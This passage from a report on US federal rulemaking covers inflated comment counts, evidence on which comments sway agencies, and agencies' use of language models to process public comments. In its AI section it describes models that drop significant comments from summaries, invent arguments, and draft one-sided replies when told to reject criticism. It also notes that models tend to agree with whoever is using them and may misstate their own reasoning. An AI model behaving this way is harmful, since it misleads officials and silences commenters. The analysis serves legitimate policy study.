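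Their real target was a much more prominent docket. On 29 May the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, had proposed a rule on federal grants that would, among other changes, let political appointees decide which research the government funds. The docket had 496,769 comments when it closed on 13 July, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Chemnick (2026), in *Trump grant rule sparks fears of politicized federal funding*, reported nearly half a million comments, and the Environmental Protection Network put the number in the headline of *Nearly 500,000 Comments Submitted in Response to Trump Administration’s Proposal* (2026) to show the strength of opposition.

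OMB had posted only about 50,000 comments by then, and Marcum and Haddad saw nothing in the pace of posting to suggest that 450,000 more were waiting. They guessed that the true number was close to 50,000. By October OMB had posted 164,654, more than three times their guess but only a third of the total on display.

The figure of 164,654 counts submissions, not people, so a letter with 500 signatures counts once. Some of the 332,000 comments that never appeared may be real signatures on joint letters, but the public figures don't show how many.

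Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, later worked out when the form changed. The General Services Administration (GSA), which runs the site, generates the form from a single code file that it renames at each update, and the Internet Archive keeps old copies. The question about numbers is in the copy saved at 12:15 pm on 4 September but not in the one saved at 3:14 pm. On 10 September GSA also rewrote the label on the total to explain that it covers submissions received, including unpublished ones. Marcum and Haddad don't know whether their work prompted the change.

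GSA did not correct the old totals. In October the grant docket still showed 496,606 comments, and the wilderness docket showed 1,037,743, although only 4,477 were posted. Subtracting the 999,999 that the researchers entered from the wilderness total leaves about 37,700, more than eight times the number posted. Other people may have entered large numbers too, or the Bureau may have held back thousands of copies.

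To look for earlier cases, Marcum and Haddad drew a random sample of 300 proposed rules whose comment periods had closed between January 2025 and early September 2026. For most of them, the numbers of comments received and posted were close. The strangest exception was a Federal Aviation Administration maintenance order for one Airbus model, a type of notice that usually draws a handful of comments, which showed 656,575 received and four posted. A Copyright Office rule on paying royalties through a government website showed 91,510 received and none posted. Marcum and Haddad can't prove that anyone inflated these totals, but they can't think of another explanation. Nobody had an obvious motive to fake a campaign on either rule, so a filer may have typed the wrong thing into the box.

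The two figures can also differ for a legitimate reason, because the EPA often posts one letter to represent thousands of identical ones. Regulations.gov lists 121,798 comments received and 2,095 posted for the agency's 2026 proposal on which waters federal law protects, and 47 of the posted records each represent a mass comment campaign.

Devin Judge-Lord, who studies mass commenting and had read the July post, pointed out a drawback of the fix before GSA made it. He had checked every attachment between 2005 and 2020 that claimed to represent more than 99 comments, and found inflated numbers only in filings that did not come from legitimate organisations. Legitimate organisations have a reputation to lose with the agencies they want to persuade. He argued that if a group can raise the total only by having each supporter file separately, it will ask them to do that, and agencies will miss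 more good comments among the extra filings. A joint letter from 40,000 people now adds one to the total, so groups that care about the headline number have a reason to ask for separate filings.

### How many comments a rule usually draws

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) analysed 62,432 rulemaking dockets on Regulations.gov, with 19.77 million published comments, to tell whether 164,654 comments is a lot. The average is about 317 comments per docket, which is a poor guide to the typical docket. For example, if 99 dockets draw 20 comments each and one draws 30,000, the average is about 320.

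The real distribution has a similar shape. Marcum and Paine describe it as heavy-tailed and roughly a power law, meaning that each time a comment threshold is multiplied by ten, the share of dockets above it falls by the same proportion. In recent years a strict power law no longer fits, and a lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the count follows a bell curve, does about as well in the tail. On either curve, a small number of dockets accounts for most of the comments. Totals above 100,000 are rare. At the low end of the rules that Marcum and Haddad checked in October, a government procurement rule had drawn 95 comments, a personnel rule 81 and a nuclear safety agency's rule 52.

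Agencies published about 46,000 comments a year between 2000 and 2007, 279,000 a year between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million a year between 2016 and 2025. A larger share of dockets now attracts organised responses, and dockets with thousands of comments, once rare, are becoming common. Marcum and Paine found that the growth did not come from agencies opening more dockets.

The data omit or undercount some large dockets. The FCC and several financial regulators run their own comment systems, so the 2017 net neutrality comments are missing. The figures include only published comments, so they show just 2,095 for the EPA's water proposal. Marcum and Paine warn that data from the early years are less reliable, because agencies moved to the site gradually and uploaded some old rules with the wrong dates.

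### Votes and evidence

The APA requires agencies to consider the relevant matter in comments but does not mention their number. Richard Pierce, a law professor, defended this focus on content in a statement attached to ACUS's *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021). He blamed the whole problem of mass and fake comments on a mistaken belief that rulemaking is a plebiscite. He argued that companies and campaigners will spend money to increase the count as long as they think it matters.

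Comment counts are a poor measure of public opinion partly because commenters choose themselves. Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* shows that most commenters supported draft policies under President Obama and opposed them under President Trump, which he attributes to the partisan leanings of the groups that mobilise people. Marcum and Haddad's *The Public Rejects OMB's Federal Financial Assistance Rule* (2026) found that 94 per cent of about 51,000 comments on the grant rule opposed it, and that only about 16 per cent were form letters. AIP reports that a separate analysis by the news site STAT and researchers at the University of North Carolina put opposition at around 95 per cent. The two analyses agree closely about the commenters, but the paper's title overstates the result, because the public at large did not comment. A poll of a thousand people chosen at random would measure national opinion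 better than all 164,654 comments.

A second reason is that Congress usually decides what an agency must weigh. Nina Mendelson, who thinks agencies should take individual comments more seriously, accepts that popularity is irrelevant to some decisions. Under the Endangered Species Act, for example, an agency deciding whether an animal is endangered must assess its habitat and chances of survival. An agency that refused to protect a fish because 50,000 letters opposed protection would be worse off in court than one that ignored the letters, since it would have relied on a factor Congress did not intend it to consider.

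But other statutes require agencies to decide questions that engineering studies can't settle and that people's views can help answer. In another statement attached to the ACUS recommendation, Mendelson points out that section 553 lets people submit "data, views, or arguments", not just data. The Bureau of Land Management, for example, has to balance recreation and scenery against mining and timber. A 2010 disability rule depended partly on how much a nearby accessible toilet matters to the dignity of someone in a wheelchair.

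Public acceptance can also decide whether a rule works. In the 1970s many new American cars would not start until the front seatbelts were fastened, and drivers objected so strongly that Congress intervened. Mendelson cites Justice Rehnquist's dissent in the airbag case, in which he mentioned the risk of public resistance. She also describes how the Coast Guard, without asking the public, set up zones on the Great Lakes in the early 2000s for firing practice with live ammunition. The agency thought the plan justified and nearly free of risk, then abandoned it. Mendelson argues that a serious effort to collect comments would have revealed the opposition in time.

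Even where numbers are relevant, a count of comments proves less than it seems to. Suppose a statute requires an agency to weigh how much a rule on diagnostic software would burden small clinics, and 3,000 clinics write that the paperwork would take a nurse two hours a week. If the letters are genuine, at least 3,000 clinics expect that burden. The letters don't show what share of clinics would face it, because clinics without the problem have no reason to write. If one trade association drafted all the letters and the clinics signed without measuring anything, the letters amount to one estimate. If the association used clinics' names without asking, the letters don't even establish that 3,000 clinics expect the burden. False attribution therefore does the most harm in the few cases where numbers count as evidence.

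Mendelson proposes that agencies treat a large volume of comments as a "yellow flag" that prompts them to find out why people object and how strongly, and that they answer the comments at least briefly. This seems right, and it would take agencies little work. The standard for a reply is also undemanding, since she considers the FCC's replies in the net neutrality proceedings reasonable examples.

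### Whose comments change rules

Agencies may care about who sends comments as well as how many people do. Yackee and Yackee (2006) compared almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001 with the content of the 30-odd rules they addressed. Business commenters had an important influence on the final rules, but other commenters did not. The influence of businesses also grew with their share of the commenters.

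This correlation has at least three possible causes. Officials may favour business, or businesses may send better evidence, which the law obliges officials to take seriously. Businesses may also ask for changes the agency was already inclined to make, perhaps after talks before the proposal. A researcher could separate these causes only by sending an agency the same comment under different names, and agencies cannot run that experiment on real rules without deceiving someone.

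Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?* found that, in rules with large economic effects, agencies made some change on 42 per cent of the issues that commenters raised. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, but requests to change the policy succeeded much less often, so an agency can appear responsive while keeping its policy. The 42 per cent figure also doesn't separate out changes the agencies would have made anyway.

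The fullest evidence on mass campaigns is about the EPA. Steven Balla, a political scientist, and colleagues examined 1,049 campaigns in 22 of its rulemakings between 2012 and 2017. The EPA referred to the campaigns in its responses less often than to other comments, and its final rules matched the campaigns' requests less often too. The sponsors came from different sides. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns* lists 411 campaigns by environmental groups, 97 by farming interests and 89 by the energy sector.

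Campaigns may fail because officials discount copied letters, but the letters also contain little to act on. They average 223 words, according to Prasad, and tend to ask an agency to make a rule much stronger or drop it. A trade association's engineer might ask for a different test temperature, which is far easier to grant. Comparing the two kinds of comment therefore can't show whether the same short request would have done better in one letter from a well-known group. The comparison is consistent with the law, which requires an agency to respond to new facts but not to additional signatures.

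Interest groups can also influence a rule outside the comment file by lobbying staff at OMB, which reviews significant rules before agencies publish them. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review. Lobbying was associated with changes to the rule, and change was more likely when only business groups lobbied. They found no such pattern when only public interest groups did. They used a selection model, a statistical method that tries to correct for a non-random sample. The correction depends on assumptions that nobody can fully test, so the result is better evidence than a simple comparison but not proof.

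Comments can also look independent when they are not. *Hall of Mirrors* (Bertrand et al., 2021) matched comments on federal rules from 2003 to 2016 with grants from companies' charitable foundations to non-profit groups. Shortly after a company donated to a group, the group became more likely to comment on the same rules as the company, and its comments were closer in content to the company's than those of other non-profits were. When the company's recent grantees had commented, the agency's discussion in the final rule resembled the company's comments more closely.

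The timing makes the link between donations and comments fairly persuasive, though a company might also give money to a group because the group was already planning to work on an issue. The last finding is weaker, because an agency that quotes an argument at length to reject it will also produce similar wording, so the similarity does not show that the company persuaded the agency. Still, officials may receive two comments that agree and have the same source of money, and the docket may not reveal it.

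All these studies cover rules from before language models could draft a detailed technical comment for anyone who asked, and none concerns rules on AI. If businesses do well because they can pay for good drafting, their advantage should shrink as drafting gets cheaper. But the advantage will last if it comes from data that nobody else has, and AI developers hold a great deal of such data.

### What ACUS told agencies to do

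ACUS adopted its recommendation in June 2021, a few weeks after the New York attorney general's report on the net neutrality docket. Agencies may decide for themselves whether to follow the recommendation (ACUS, *Adoption of Recommendations*, 2021).

For mass campaigns, ACUS mainly wants to reduce agencies' work. It says GSA should supply a common tool for grouping identical and near-identical comments, which agencies now also do with language models. Agencies may invite organisers to send one letter with many signatures. They may also post a single example of a repeated letter if they explain the policy and people can still check that their own comment arrived. Any total an agency reports should include the copies, and ideally the agency should also report the number of copies separately.

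This last recommendation fits awkwardly with the September 2026 repair, which stopped counting the people behind a joint letter. The old form followed the spirit of the recommendation but accepted every filer's count unchecked. A safer version could count signatures only after the agency has looked at the file.

Under the recommendation, agencies should flag or separate the computer-generated comments they have identified, as far as feasible, but they need not search for them. An agency that knowingly relies on such a comment should say so when it publishes the final rule. This advice was sensible in 2021, when computer-generated comments were often easy to recognize. Agencies can now seldom identify them, and a strict reading of the advice could cover even the haulage owner's letter about brakes.

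ACUS recommends that agencies let people report comments falsely filed in their names, even after the deadline, and ask to have the comment removed or made anonymous. If an agency relies on a comment that it knows carries a false name, it should keep an anonymous version in the docket and disclose the fact in the final rule. This process depends on victims finding out, and few people search federal dockets for their own names. Weiss's confirmation codes would help when an impostor gives the victim's real email address, because the code would alert the victim.

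The recommendation takes no position on how much weight the number of comments deserves, and people on both sides of that question were uneasy with it. Before ACUS adopted it, Free Press' *Pro-Democracy Groups and Leaders Urge Federal Agencies Not to Silence Public* warned against treating real public comments like fraudulent ones, and expressed concern that the draft still made mass comments look like a nuisance. Pierce and Randolph May, a lawyer who had commented in every net neutrality proceeding for fifteen years, wanted a further project on discouraging mass campaigns. May testified from experience that the 22 million comments of 2017 often overwhelmed the FCC's filing system and made it nearly impossible to search for comments with useful data. The FCC had said the comments did not impede its own work, but people outside the agency also need to read a docket to answer one another.

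ACUS is returning to the subject with a project on how agencies receive, publish, analyse and answer comments, including their use of contractors and AI tools, according to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026). PRIA's *Gov Wants Tips on Faster App Decisions* (2026) reports that ACUS asked the public for information in October 2026, with replies due by 28 December. ACUS's consultants will take part in a full meeting in December 2027 or June 2028, so new advice is at least a year away.

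In 2024 the House of Representatives passed the Comment Integrity and Management Act, which would have required agencies to verify that a human had submitted each electronic comment. The bill did not become law.

### Identity checks and anonymous comments

Regulations.gov already has a test meant to keep out automated programs, but the test doesn't verify who the visitor is. Someone submitting comments by hand under a thousand stolen names can pass it every time, and software that can operate a web browser is making such tests easier to beat. To stop impersonation, the site would have to check identity, for instance against a government document.

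A check like that would have blocked most of the 2017 fraud, but it would also keep out people with good reasons to hide their names. One of the most heavily commented proposals of 2026 came from the Census Bureau and would exclude undocumented immigrants from the population figures that decide how many seats each state gets in the House. Undocumented immigrants who wanted to object would have good reason not to show the government an identity document. An engineer who knows that her employer's safety figures are wrong might submit the most valuable comment in the docket, but she would risk her job by signing it.

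Anonymity matters little to the agency when officials can check a comment's point. The purchase orders that prove the test trucks had new tyres would prove it just as well without the mechanic's name. Anonymity matters more when the comment's value depends on who wrote it. Mendelson's examples include a wheelchair user commenting on a disability rule, a resident who lives beside a pipeline, and a member of a Tribe describing what a piece of public land means to its people. Officials can't give such testimony full weight without some reason to believe that the witness is real.

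A compulsory identity check would therefore exclude useful commenters to protect a comment count that has little legal value. A voluntary check makes more sense. Commenters who want officials to rely on their experience could confirm their identity to the agency, with the option of keeping their name off the public site, and everyone else could still file anonymously. Officials would have to avoid treating unconfirmed comments as worthless.

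The case for checking is much stronger for bulk filings, because an organisation that says it speaks for 40,000 people has little claim to anonymity. Judge-Lord suggests accepting such files only from official organisations, which could prove their status with a tax number. GSA could then resume counting joint letters, with an organisation answerable for each count.

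## Agencies that use AI to read and answer comments

An agency that receives 160,000 comments on a rule has to find and answer the few that need a response. Agencies have long paid contractors to do much of the reading. Some now use language models for parts of the work, and a few officials have proposed using them for nearly all of it. A rule that leaves a significant comment unanswered is equally vulnerable in court whether a person or a program overlooked it.

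### What agencies do and what they have planned

The best evidence of actual use concerns sorting comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report from August, reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative model to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral on a proposed rule. It also reports that the Department of Transportation, according to its own AI plans, uses software that works through several steps by itself to categorise comments and detect their tone. The EPA has announced that it will sort comments with AI but maintains that "human supervision and input are still required throughout comment processing", according to Ascher and Lewis's *Toward Minimum Administrative Law Standards for Agency Usage of AI*. Skerry's *Don't Believe the Hype* (2026), a memo for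 the advocacy group Public Citizen, reports that OMB has explored grouping comments by topic.

Sorting comments by support and opposition is an odd place to start, because a commenter's position is the least legally important part of a comment. The mechanic who noticed that all forty test trucks had new tyres might strongly support a braking standard. A tool that files his letter under "supports" would classify it correctly but omit the observation about the tyres, which is what the Department needs to know.

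The most ambitious plan came from DOGE, the cost-cutting office that President Trump set up in 2025. That summer the Washington Post obtained its proposal to use AI to help rescind half of all federal regulations by January 2026. DOGE said the software would save 93 per cent of the working hours by automating research, drafting and comment analysis. People would spend 12 minutes reviewing each AI-generated repeal proposal and 0.01 seconds on each comment.

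The figure of 0.01 seconds per comment makes sense only as an average. Someone reading 250 words a minute needs about 54 seconds for a campaign letter of typical length, so that average allows time to read roughly one letter in 5,000. For the 112,000 comments on the EPA's Good Neighbor Plan, the total would be 19 minutes.

By February 2026, when Ascher and Lewis wrote, DOGE had disbanded and the expected wave of repeals had not reached the White House for review. DOGE staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) did develop SweetREX, a tool meant to find parts of regulations that no statute requires. HUD later refused to release more than 100 documents about how its DOGE team had used AI to pick out rules to change or eliminate, according to the Freedom of the Press Foundation. Those documents point to the use of AI to choose targets for repeal, but they don't show that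 a model read or answered any comments.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the Department of Transportation intended to write proposed rules with Google's Gemini. Skerry quotes the Department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, who said that a draft should take no more than 20 minutes and reach White House reviewers within 30 days. He added, "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ." Mike Horton, the Department's former acting chief AI officer, compared the plan to having a high-school intern write the rules, according to the trade news site PYMNTS. The Department has lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees since the change of administration, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people remain to check the drafts.

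By September 2026, the law professor Bridget Dooling had written that agencies' use of AI to write regulations was no longer hypothetical. In the abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Dooling on Outside Helpers, Rulemaking, and the Presumption of Regularity* (2026), she adds that agencies do not acknowledge this use in specific rulemakings. Outsiders therefore can't tell which rulemakings involved AI.

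### The Education Department lawsuits

In July 2025 Student Defense, a non-profit legal group, asked the Education Department under the Freedom of Information Act for its contracts, policies, emails, training materials and technical descriptions concerning AI in rulemaking. The Department acknowledged the request and wrote in August that it had passed it to the right office, but sent no further reply. On 2 October the group sued in the federal trial court in Washington. It had filed a similar suit two weeks earlier about comments on changes to Public Service Loan Forgiveness, which cancels some public employees' student debt (Student Defense's *Oversight of the use of AI in Federal Rulemaking*).

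Some accounts treat the October suit as evidence that the Department uses AI on comments. Skerry, for example, writes that the Department appears to have done so. Student Defense's *Complaint* (2025) makes a weaker claim, citing reports that agencies "may use" AI to review and respond to comments. The four publications it cites for this are about AI and rulemaking in general. The group's own press release, Student Defense (2025), refers to "alleged use". The suit seeks information, and the Department might turn out to have used AI heavily or not at all.

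On 4 June 2026 the group filed two more suits over five newer requests, two of which concern AI in rulemaking. By then about three months had passed, though the law gives agencies 20 business days to respond. Student Defense (2026) quotes its chief counsel accusing the Department of leaving students and borrowers "in the dark". If the group won any of these cases, the Department would have to release records, but the judge would not have to decide whether agencies may use a model to review comments.

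### How a good comment can get lost

If the Department of Transportation received 50,000 comments on its standard for driverless trucks and processed them all with software, a mechanic's point about the tyres could disappear at any stage.

The software first removes duplicates by grouping nearly identical letters and keeping one from each group, much as ACUS advises. But a mechanic may have signed his union's form letter and added a sentence: "All forty test trucks had new tyres, and most trucks on the road do not." If the form letter is 223 words long, his version is 94 per cent identical to the others, and a program looking for near-copies will discard it. To avoid this, the agency can remove the shared text and have someone read what remains. A program that reads only the text box would also miss any purchase orders he attached. The software does not catch letters that a language model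 has reworded, so thousands of apparently separate comments remain and make the others hard to find.

Next, a model assigns each remaining comment to a theme, such as cost, jobs or road safety. It might file a letter about tyres under maintenance costs, which would send it to an economist who doesn't know how the engineers ran the test. A single label is more likely to miss an important point in a long comment. The sentence the Supreme Court relied on when it suspended the Good Neighbor Plan was in a forty-page letter, and a label such as "opposes the federal plan" would have been accurate but wouldn't have directed staff to that sentence. A better system splits each comment into separate points before labelling them.

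The model then condenses each theme. Nine hundred comments about testing might become two pages, including the line "some commenters questioned the test conditions". That line is true, but it leaves out the tyres, so nobody reading it would think to check them. Summaries tend to keep points that many people make, but a point can be significant even if only one person makes it. If a theme is too long for the model to process at once, the program summarises it in batches and then summarises the summaries, so a detail can be lost at either stage. The summary may also include an argument that no commenter made.

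Drafting the replies is the riskiest stage because the drafts can look so good. The model might write that the Department "carefully considered the condition of the test vehicles and finds them representative" when nobody there had thought about it. Aida points out in *Ticking the Boxes* that the instructions can decide the answer in advance. An official could tell the model to "rebut and reject all critical comments". An employee given the same order might develop doubts while writing. Aida thinks even neutral instructions could yield more closed-minded drafts than people would write, because models tend to agree with whoever is using them. That tendency varies a good deal between models, but the official's instruction would be a problem with any of them.

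Finally, a person checks the draft. If the reviewer gets only the summary and the reply, the two will be consistent because the same model wrote both, and neither will show that a comment is missing. Somebody also has to look through the comments the software set aside, and a small sample isn't enough. Suppose the software set aside 40,000 comments, and a reviewer reads 300 of them at random and finds none that needed an answer. The reviewer can then be 95 per cent confident only that fewer than about 1 per cent of the 40,000 are significant, which could still mean up to about 400 comments. If only five are significant, the reviewer would have to read some 18,000 to have a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one.

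Overall accuracy hides this problem. If 40 of the 50,000 comments are significant, a program that marks every comment as insignificant is 99.92 per cent accurate. The useful measure is the share of significant comments that a tool catches. An agency could test this on an old docket where the right answers are known. The 2017 net neutrality docket would be a hard and fair test, since the D.C. Circuit has identified comments that the FCC should have answered.

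People make all these mistakes too. The FCC and the EPA left important comments unanswered in the cases they lost, and AI was not the reason for either loss. A model can also read every comment in full, which few teams of contractors could do. So the sensible design uses the model to find comments rather than to filter them out. The Department could have the model list every factual claim about the braking test, with a link to the original letter, and have its engineers read the originals. One contributor to Notice & Comment's *A Symposium for AI Skeptics, AI Believers, and Everyone in Between* similarly suggests that officials bring algorithms into their own decision process instead of adding a "human in the loop" to the machine's.

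*Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026), an essay from Harvard, compares a model to a junior employee who can do diligent and useful work that a senior colleague must check rigorously. How far to trust a model depends on the errors it tends to make, how likely they are in a given task, and how much harm they would do. On that test, an agency can safely use a model to group identical letters but should be very reluctant to let it write the replies.

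### The legal case against a rubber stamp

Ascher and Lewis, lawyers at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, consider an extreme case in which an agency uses a model to choose the policy, write the justification and rebut the comments, and an official signs after a glance. They argue that this would probably violate the APA.

One argument is that section 553, under which an agency issues a rule "after consideration of the relevant matter presented", and the *State Farm* line of cases together require officials to reason through the problem themselves. But agencies have always delegated this work. No Secretary of Transportation reads 50,000 letters, and no court expects it. The premise is easier to defend if it requires only that someone accountable to the Secretary weigh the points that matter, even if software finds them.

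The D.C. Circuit has limited delegation, saying that "dependence on severely skewed staff summaries may breach the decisionmaker's statutory duty" to consider comments. If a biased summary by staff can be unlawful, a biased summary by a model should be too, and one from a model instructed to reject all criticism could well qualify. But "may" and "severely" qualify the rule, and Ascher and Lewis concede that its scope is far from clear. A summary that omitted only the mechanic's letter would hardly count as severely skewed. His lawyer would do better to argue that the Department failed to answer a significant comment, because that argument does not depend on the use of AI.

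They also rely on cases about mathematical models. An agency that bases a rule on such a model must explain the model's assumptions and method and defend them against any challenge. By analogy, an agency that uses a language model would have to explain how it chose the model, what instructions it gave, how it checked the results and why it trusts them.

Applying the older cases to programs that sort comments is the most doubtful step in the argument. Those cases concern models that supply evidence for the rule, such as a pollution forecast, and a program that sorts letters supplies none. The analogy works when the agency treats the program's output as fact. If the preamble stated that 80 per cent of small hauliers expected higher costs, and the figure came from a model's classification of their letters, commenters would have a strong claim to know how the model classified them.

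Even then the duty might be easy to satisfy. *Machine Rulemaking*, a 2025 student note in the *Harvard Law Review*, considers a harder example, in which the Food and Drug Administration trains a model on reports of side effects. The model predicts that oral drugs with a particular chemical structure and certain ingredients are dangerous to children. Nobody can explain why, and the historical data don't confirm it, but the model has done very well in earlier tests, so the agency requires extra testing for such drugs. The note concludes that an agency can probably pass arbitrary-and-capricious review by disclosing enough about a model's design, training and testing, although this will sometimes fall short of the APA's aims of transparency and accountability. If that is enough to support an unexplained finding about children's health, publishing an error rate should be enough for a model that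 sorts comments.

Finally, Ascher and Lewis cite a D.C. Circuit statement, also about complex modelling, that the agency, and not "the computer", must answer for the policy it chooses. An official who has 12 minutes to approve a repeal takes responsibility only formally. No official would have held the reasons in the preamble before the software produced them, and Ascher and Lewis think a court might find those reasons "contrived", as the Supreme Court found the explanation for the census question. The comparison is inexact because the Secretary of Commerce hid a different reason, whereas an official who reads a model's argument and sincerely adopts it has hidden nothing. It fits much better if the official decided on the repeal first and then asked for a justification.

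Ascher and Lewis also raise the possibility of disqualification. A court can disqualify an official who has an "unalterably closed mind", though they know of no case in which a challenger has proved this. A single instruction can make a model reject every argument against a proposed rule. But the test applies to officials, so the instruction would matter mainly as evidence of whether the person who wrote it had a closed mind.

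They call their analysis provisional and accept that pure rubber-stamping may be rare. DOGE's former general counsel has written that agencies still need human lawyers and policy experts to do substantial work after the software has finished.

### Why a court may never ask

Jones and Ünel of the Institute for Policy Integrity at New York University, in *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, expect AI to make less difference in court. The APA doesn't forbid agencies from using software to gather evidence or even to recommend a policy, but the final rule has to rest on evidence, answer the significant comments and give coherent reasons. A judge is unlikely to look into how the agency wrote a rule that does all this on its face, and will strike down a rule that doesn't, whether or not the agency used AI.

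They also argue that, in the process AI would replace, agencies largely settle their rules before taking comments, industry submits comments mainly to preserve arguments for a lawsuit, and agencies write their replies to make the rule hard to attack. Contractors already read and summarise the letters. On this view, AI changes the speed and scale of delegation but not its nature.

They do see some risk that a judge who already distrusts an agency's reasons will rule against it on learning that a model wrote them. An agency would also be safer if a model proposed three standards, with the advantages and drawbacks of each, and officials chose one, than if officials adopted the only standard it proposed. They add that a model's account of its own reasoning may not reflect how it reached the result, so staff can't verify a recommendation by asking the model to justify it. They also advise using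 models trained on the agency's own data, but this helps less than it sounds because most language models have already learned from a vast amount of public text.

Jones and Ünel's claim is probably right as a prediction about litigation. Courts presume that officials have done their jobs properly (the presumption of regularity), so a challenger needs evidence that they haven't. Dooling argues that AI has undermined this presumption while making it harder to rebut, because machine-written text can pass unnoticed and agencies don't say when they use it. Before AI, the public didn't know which employee or contractor had drafted a rule either, but it could assume that the agency controlled the writing.

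Ascher and Lewis disagree with Jones and Ünel less than they seem to, because Ascher and Lewis describe what an agency may not do, while Jones and Ünel describe what a court is likely to find out. If someone leaked an instruction to reject every critical comment, challengers could use Ascher and Lewis's argument in court.

Aida worries about the rule that would pass judicial review. Judges treat a detailed written reply as good evidence that someone thought about the comment, but it stops being evidence when writing one takes almost no effort. An agency could answer more comments than ever, more individually and at greater length, without any official having read the best of them in full. *A Busier Government, Not a Better One* (Broughel, 2026) reaches a similar conclusion from economics, that if agencies' incentives stay the same, greater capacity may bring better-looking justifications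 instead of better decisions.

This would also weaken the usual check on a record. The Fifth Circuit could see that the EPA had answered a mass of detailed criticism of its eleven-car fuel test in two paragraphs. A model could have produced twenty pages. Most of the weaknesses would have remained, because the test would still have covered only eleven cars, but the judges would have had to work much harder to find them. Challengers can now use language models too, to compare every comment with its reply and look for replies that miss the point.

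### Are prompts and outputs part of the record?

Anyone who wants to know how an agency used a model will want to see its prompts (the instructions staff gave it) and its outputs. Access to these depends on three separate bodies of law. The Federal Records Act governs what an agency must keep, the Freedom of Information Act governs what it must release on request, and the rules on the administrative record govern what it must give a court.

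The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026), issued on 21 August, is the main source on which AI materials agencies must keep. Using an AI platform "does not, in and of itself, result in the creation of federal records", according to the guidance as quoted in GovExec's *National Archives says agencies' AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026). Whether records are created depends on the circumstances. FedScoop, a news site on government technology, reports that agencies must keep prompts that employees circulate to one another or use for official purposes, along with code and models written by or for the agency. They need not keep unused query results or an ordinary commercial product such as Gemini itself.

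The instruction that told a model how to sort 50,000 comments seems clearly to serve an official purpose, so the agency should keep it. The agency can discard an employee's private question to a chatbot if the answer was never used. It is harder to decide whether to keep a question whose answer shaped an employee's view but left no trace in any document. The guidance also doesn't cover e-discovery, the exchange of electronic evidence in lawsuits, so an agency that follows it fully might still lack something a court later requests.

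An agency that keeps its prompts may still try to withhold them under Exemption 5 of the Freedom of Information Act, which covers privileged material, including internal advice that officials exchange before a decision. HUD relied on this exemption for its DOGE documents, describing part of what it withheld as "deliberative AI input". The Freedom of the Press Foundation objects that HUD had no apparent precedent or Justice Department guidance for the claim. The objection is fair, but the claim is not absurd. If an official writes to a colleague, "Give me the best arguments for repealing this rule", the message is classic internal deliberation, and sending the same words to a model reveals just as much about the official's thinking. An instruction to sort letters into twelve categories reveals almost nothing about that thinking and looks more like an office procedure.

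A similar line would work for the administrative record. Drafts, including a model's draft replies, and internal advice normally stay out of it. But the record includes whatever the agency considered, and that covers a model's summary if an official read it instead of the comments. Keeping such summaries out would make the D.C. Circuit's warning nearly impossible to enforce, because a judge can't tell that a summary is severely skewed without seeing it. The best compromise is to protect the arguments in officials' exchanges with models and disclose the facts about the method: which model the agency used, how it instructed the model to sort and summarise, how many comments the software set aside and what error rate the staff measured.

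Commenters have begun to ask agencies about their use of AI. According to Notice & Comment, Governing for Impact filed a comment on a proposed rule about civil servants' job protections that asked the Office of Personnel Management whether it had used AI, with which prompts, what the outputs were and how staff had checked them. The agency can probably decline to answer bare questions, since a question doesn't give it a reason to change the rule. A commenter who finds a non-existent study in the proposal's footnotes is in a much stronger position, because the agency has to address a checkable flaw in its evidence. Such a flaw might also persuade a judge to look behind the explanation in the preamble.

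None of this applies to the review of the comments, which happens after the deadline, when the public can no longer comment on it. Jones and Ünel suggest that agencies disclose the model, its developer and their own risk assessment, and invite comment on those choices. An agency could do this in the proposal. It could also promise in the proposal to publish a list of the comments its software set aside, so that the mechanic could look up his letter and complain while the Department still had time to read it.

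## The 2020 fair-housing rule on predictive models

In 2020, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) issued a fair-housing rule that would have given landlords and lenders a new defence for the models they use to choose tenants and borrowers. A federal judge blocked the rule the day before it would have taken effect.

The rule concerned disparate-impact liability, under which a practice that looks neutral can be unlawful if it harms a protected group without a good enough reason. A plaintiff does not have to prove that anyone meant to discriminate.

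In 2013, HUD set out a test for disparate-impact claims under the Fair Housing Act. If a landlord's screening score rejects 40 per cent of Black applicants and 20 per cent of white ones, a rejected applicant must first prove that the score causes the gap. The landlord must then prove that the score is necessary to a substantial, legitimate interest, such as getting the rent paid. Even then, the applicant can win by proving that a less discriminatory method, perhaps a check of past rent payments, would serve the same interest.

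In *Inclusive Communities* (2015), the Supreme Court confirmed that the Fair Housing Act allows disparate-impact claims. It also required plaintiffs to identify a policy that causes the disparity, and warned courts to leave businesses room for practical and profit-related choices. HUD cited this decision as its main reason for rewriting its 2013 test.

### Three defences for algorithms

In 2018 HUD asked the public whether the test needed changing, and received 1,923 comments. According to HUD (2019), the real estate, credit and insurance industries wanted exemptions for underwriting and risk-based pricing. They argued that underwriting has nothing to do with protected characteristics, and that lawsuits would raise costs for renters and could make credit and insurance scarcer. Some commenters wanted a safe harbour for complicated models. NMHC, an apartment industry group, had long complained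 that HUD's approach left housing providers unsure about established business practices. Opponents of the exemptions replied that only Congress can write them into the Act.

HUD's proposal of August 2019 offered three ways to defeat a claim about a model. The landlord or lender could:

1. list the model's main inputs, and show that none was a substitute or close proxy for a protected characteristic and that the model predicted credit risk or something similar;
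2. show that a recognised third party, one that sets industry standards, produced or maintained the model, and that the defendant used it as intended; or
3. show that a neutral expert had tested the model and found it statistically sound, with no close proxies among its inputs.

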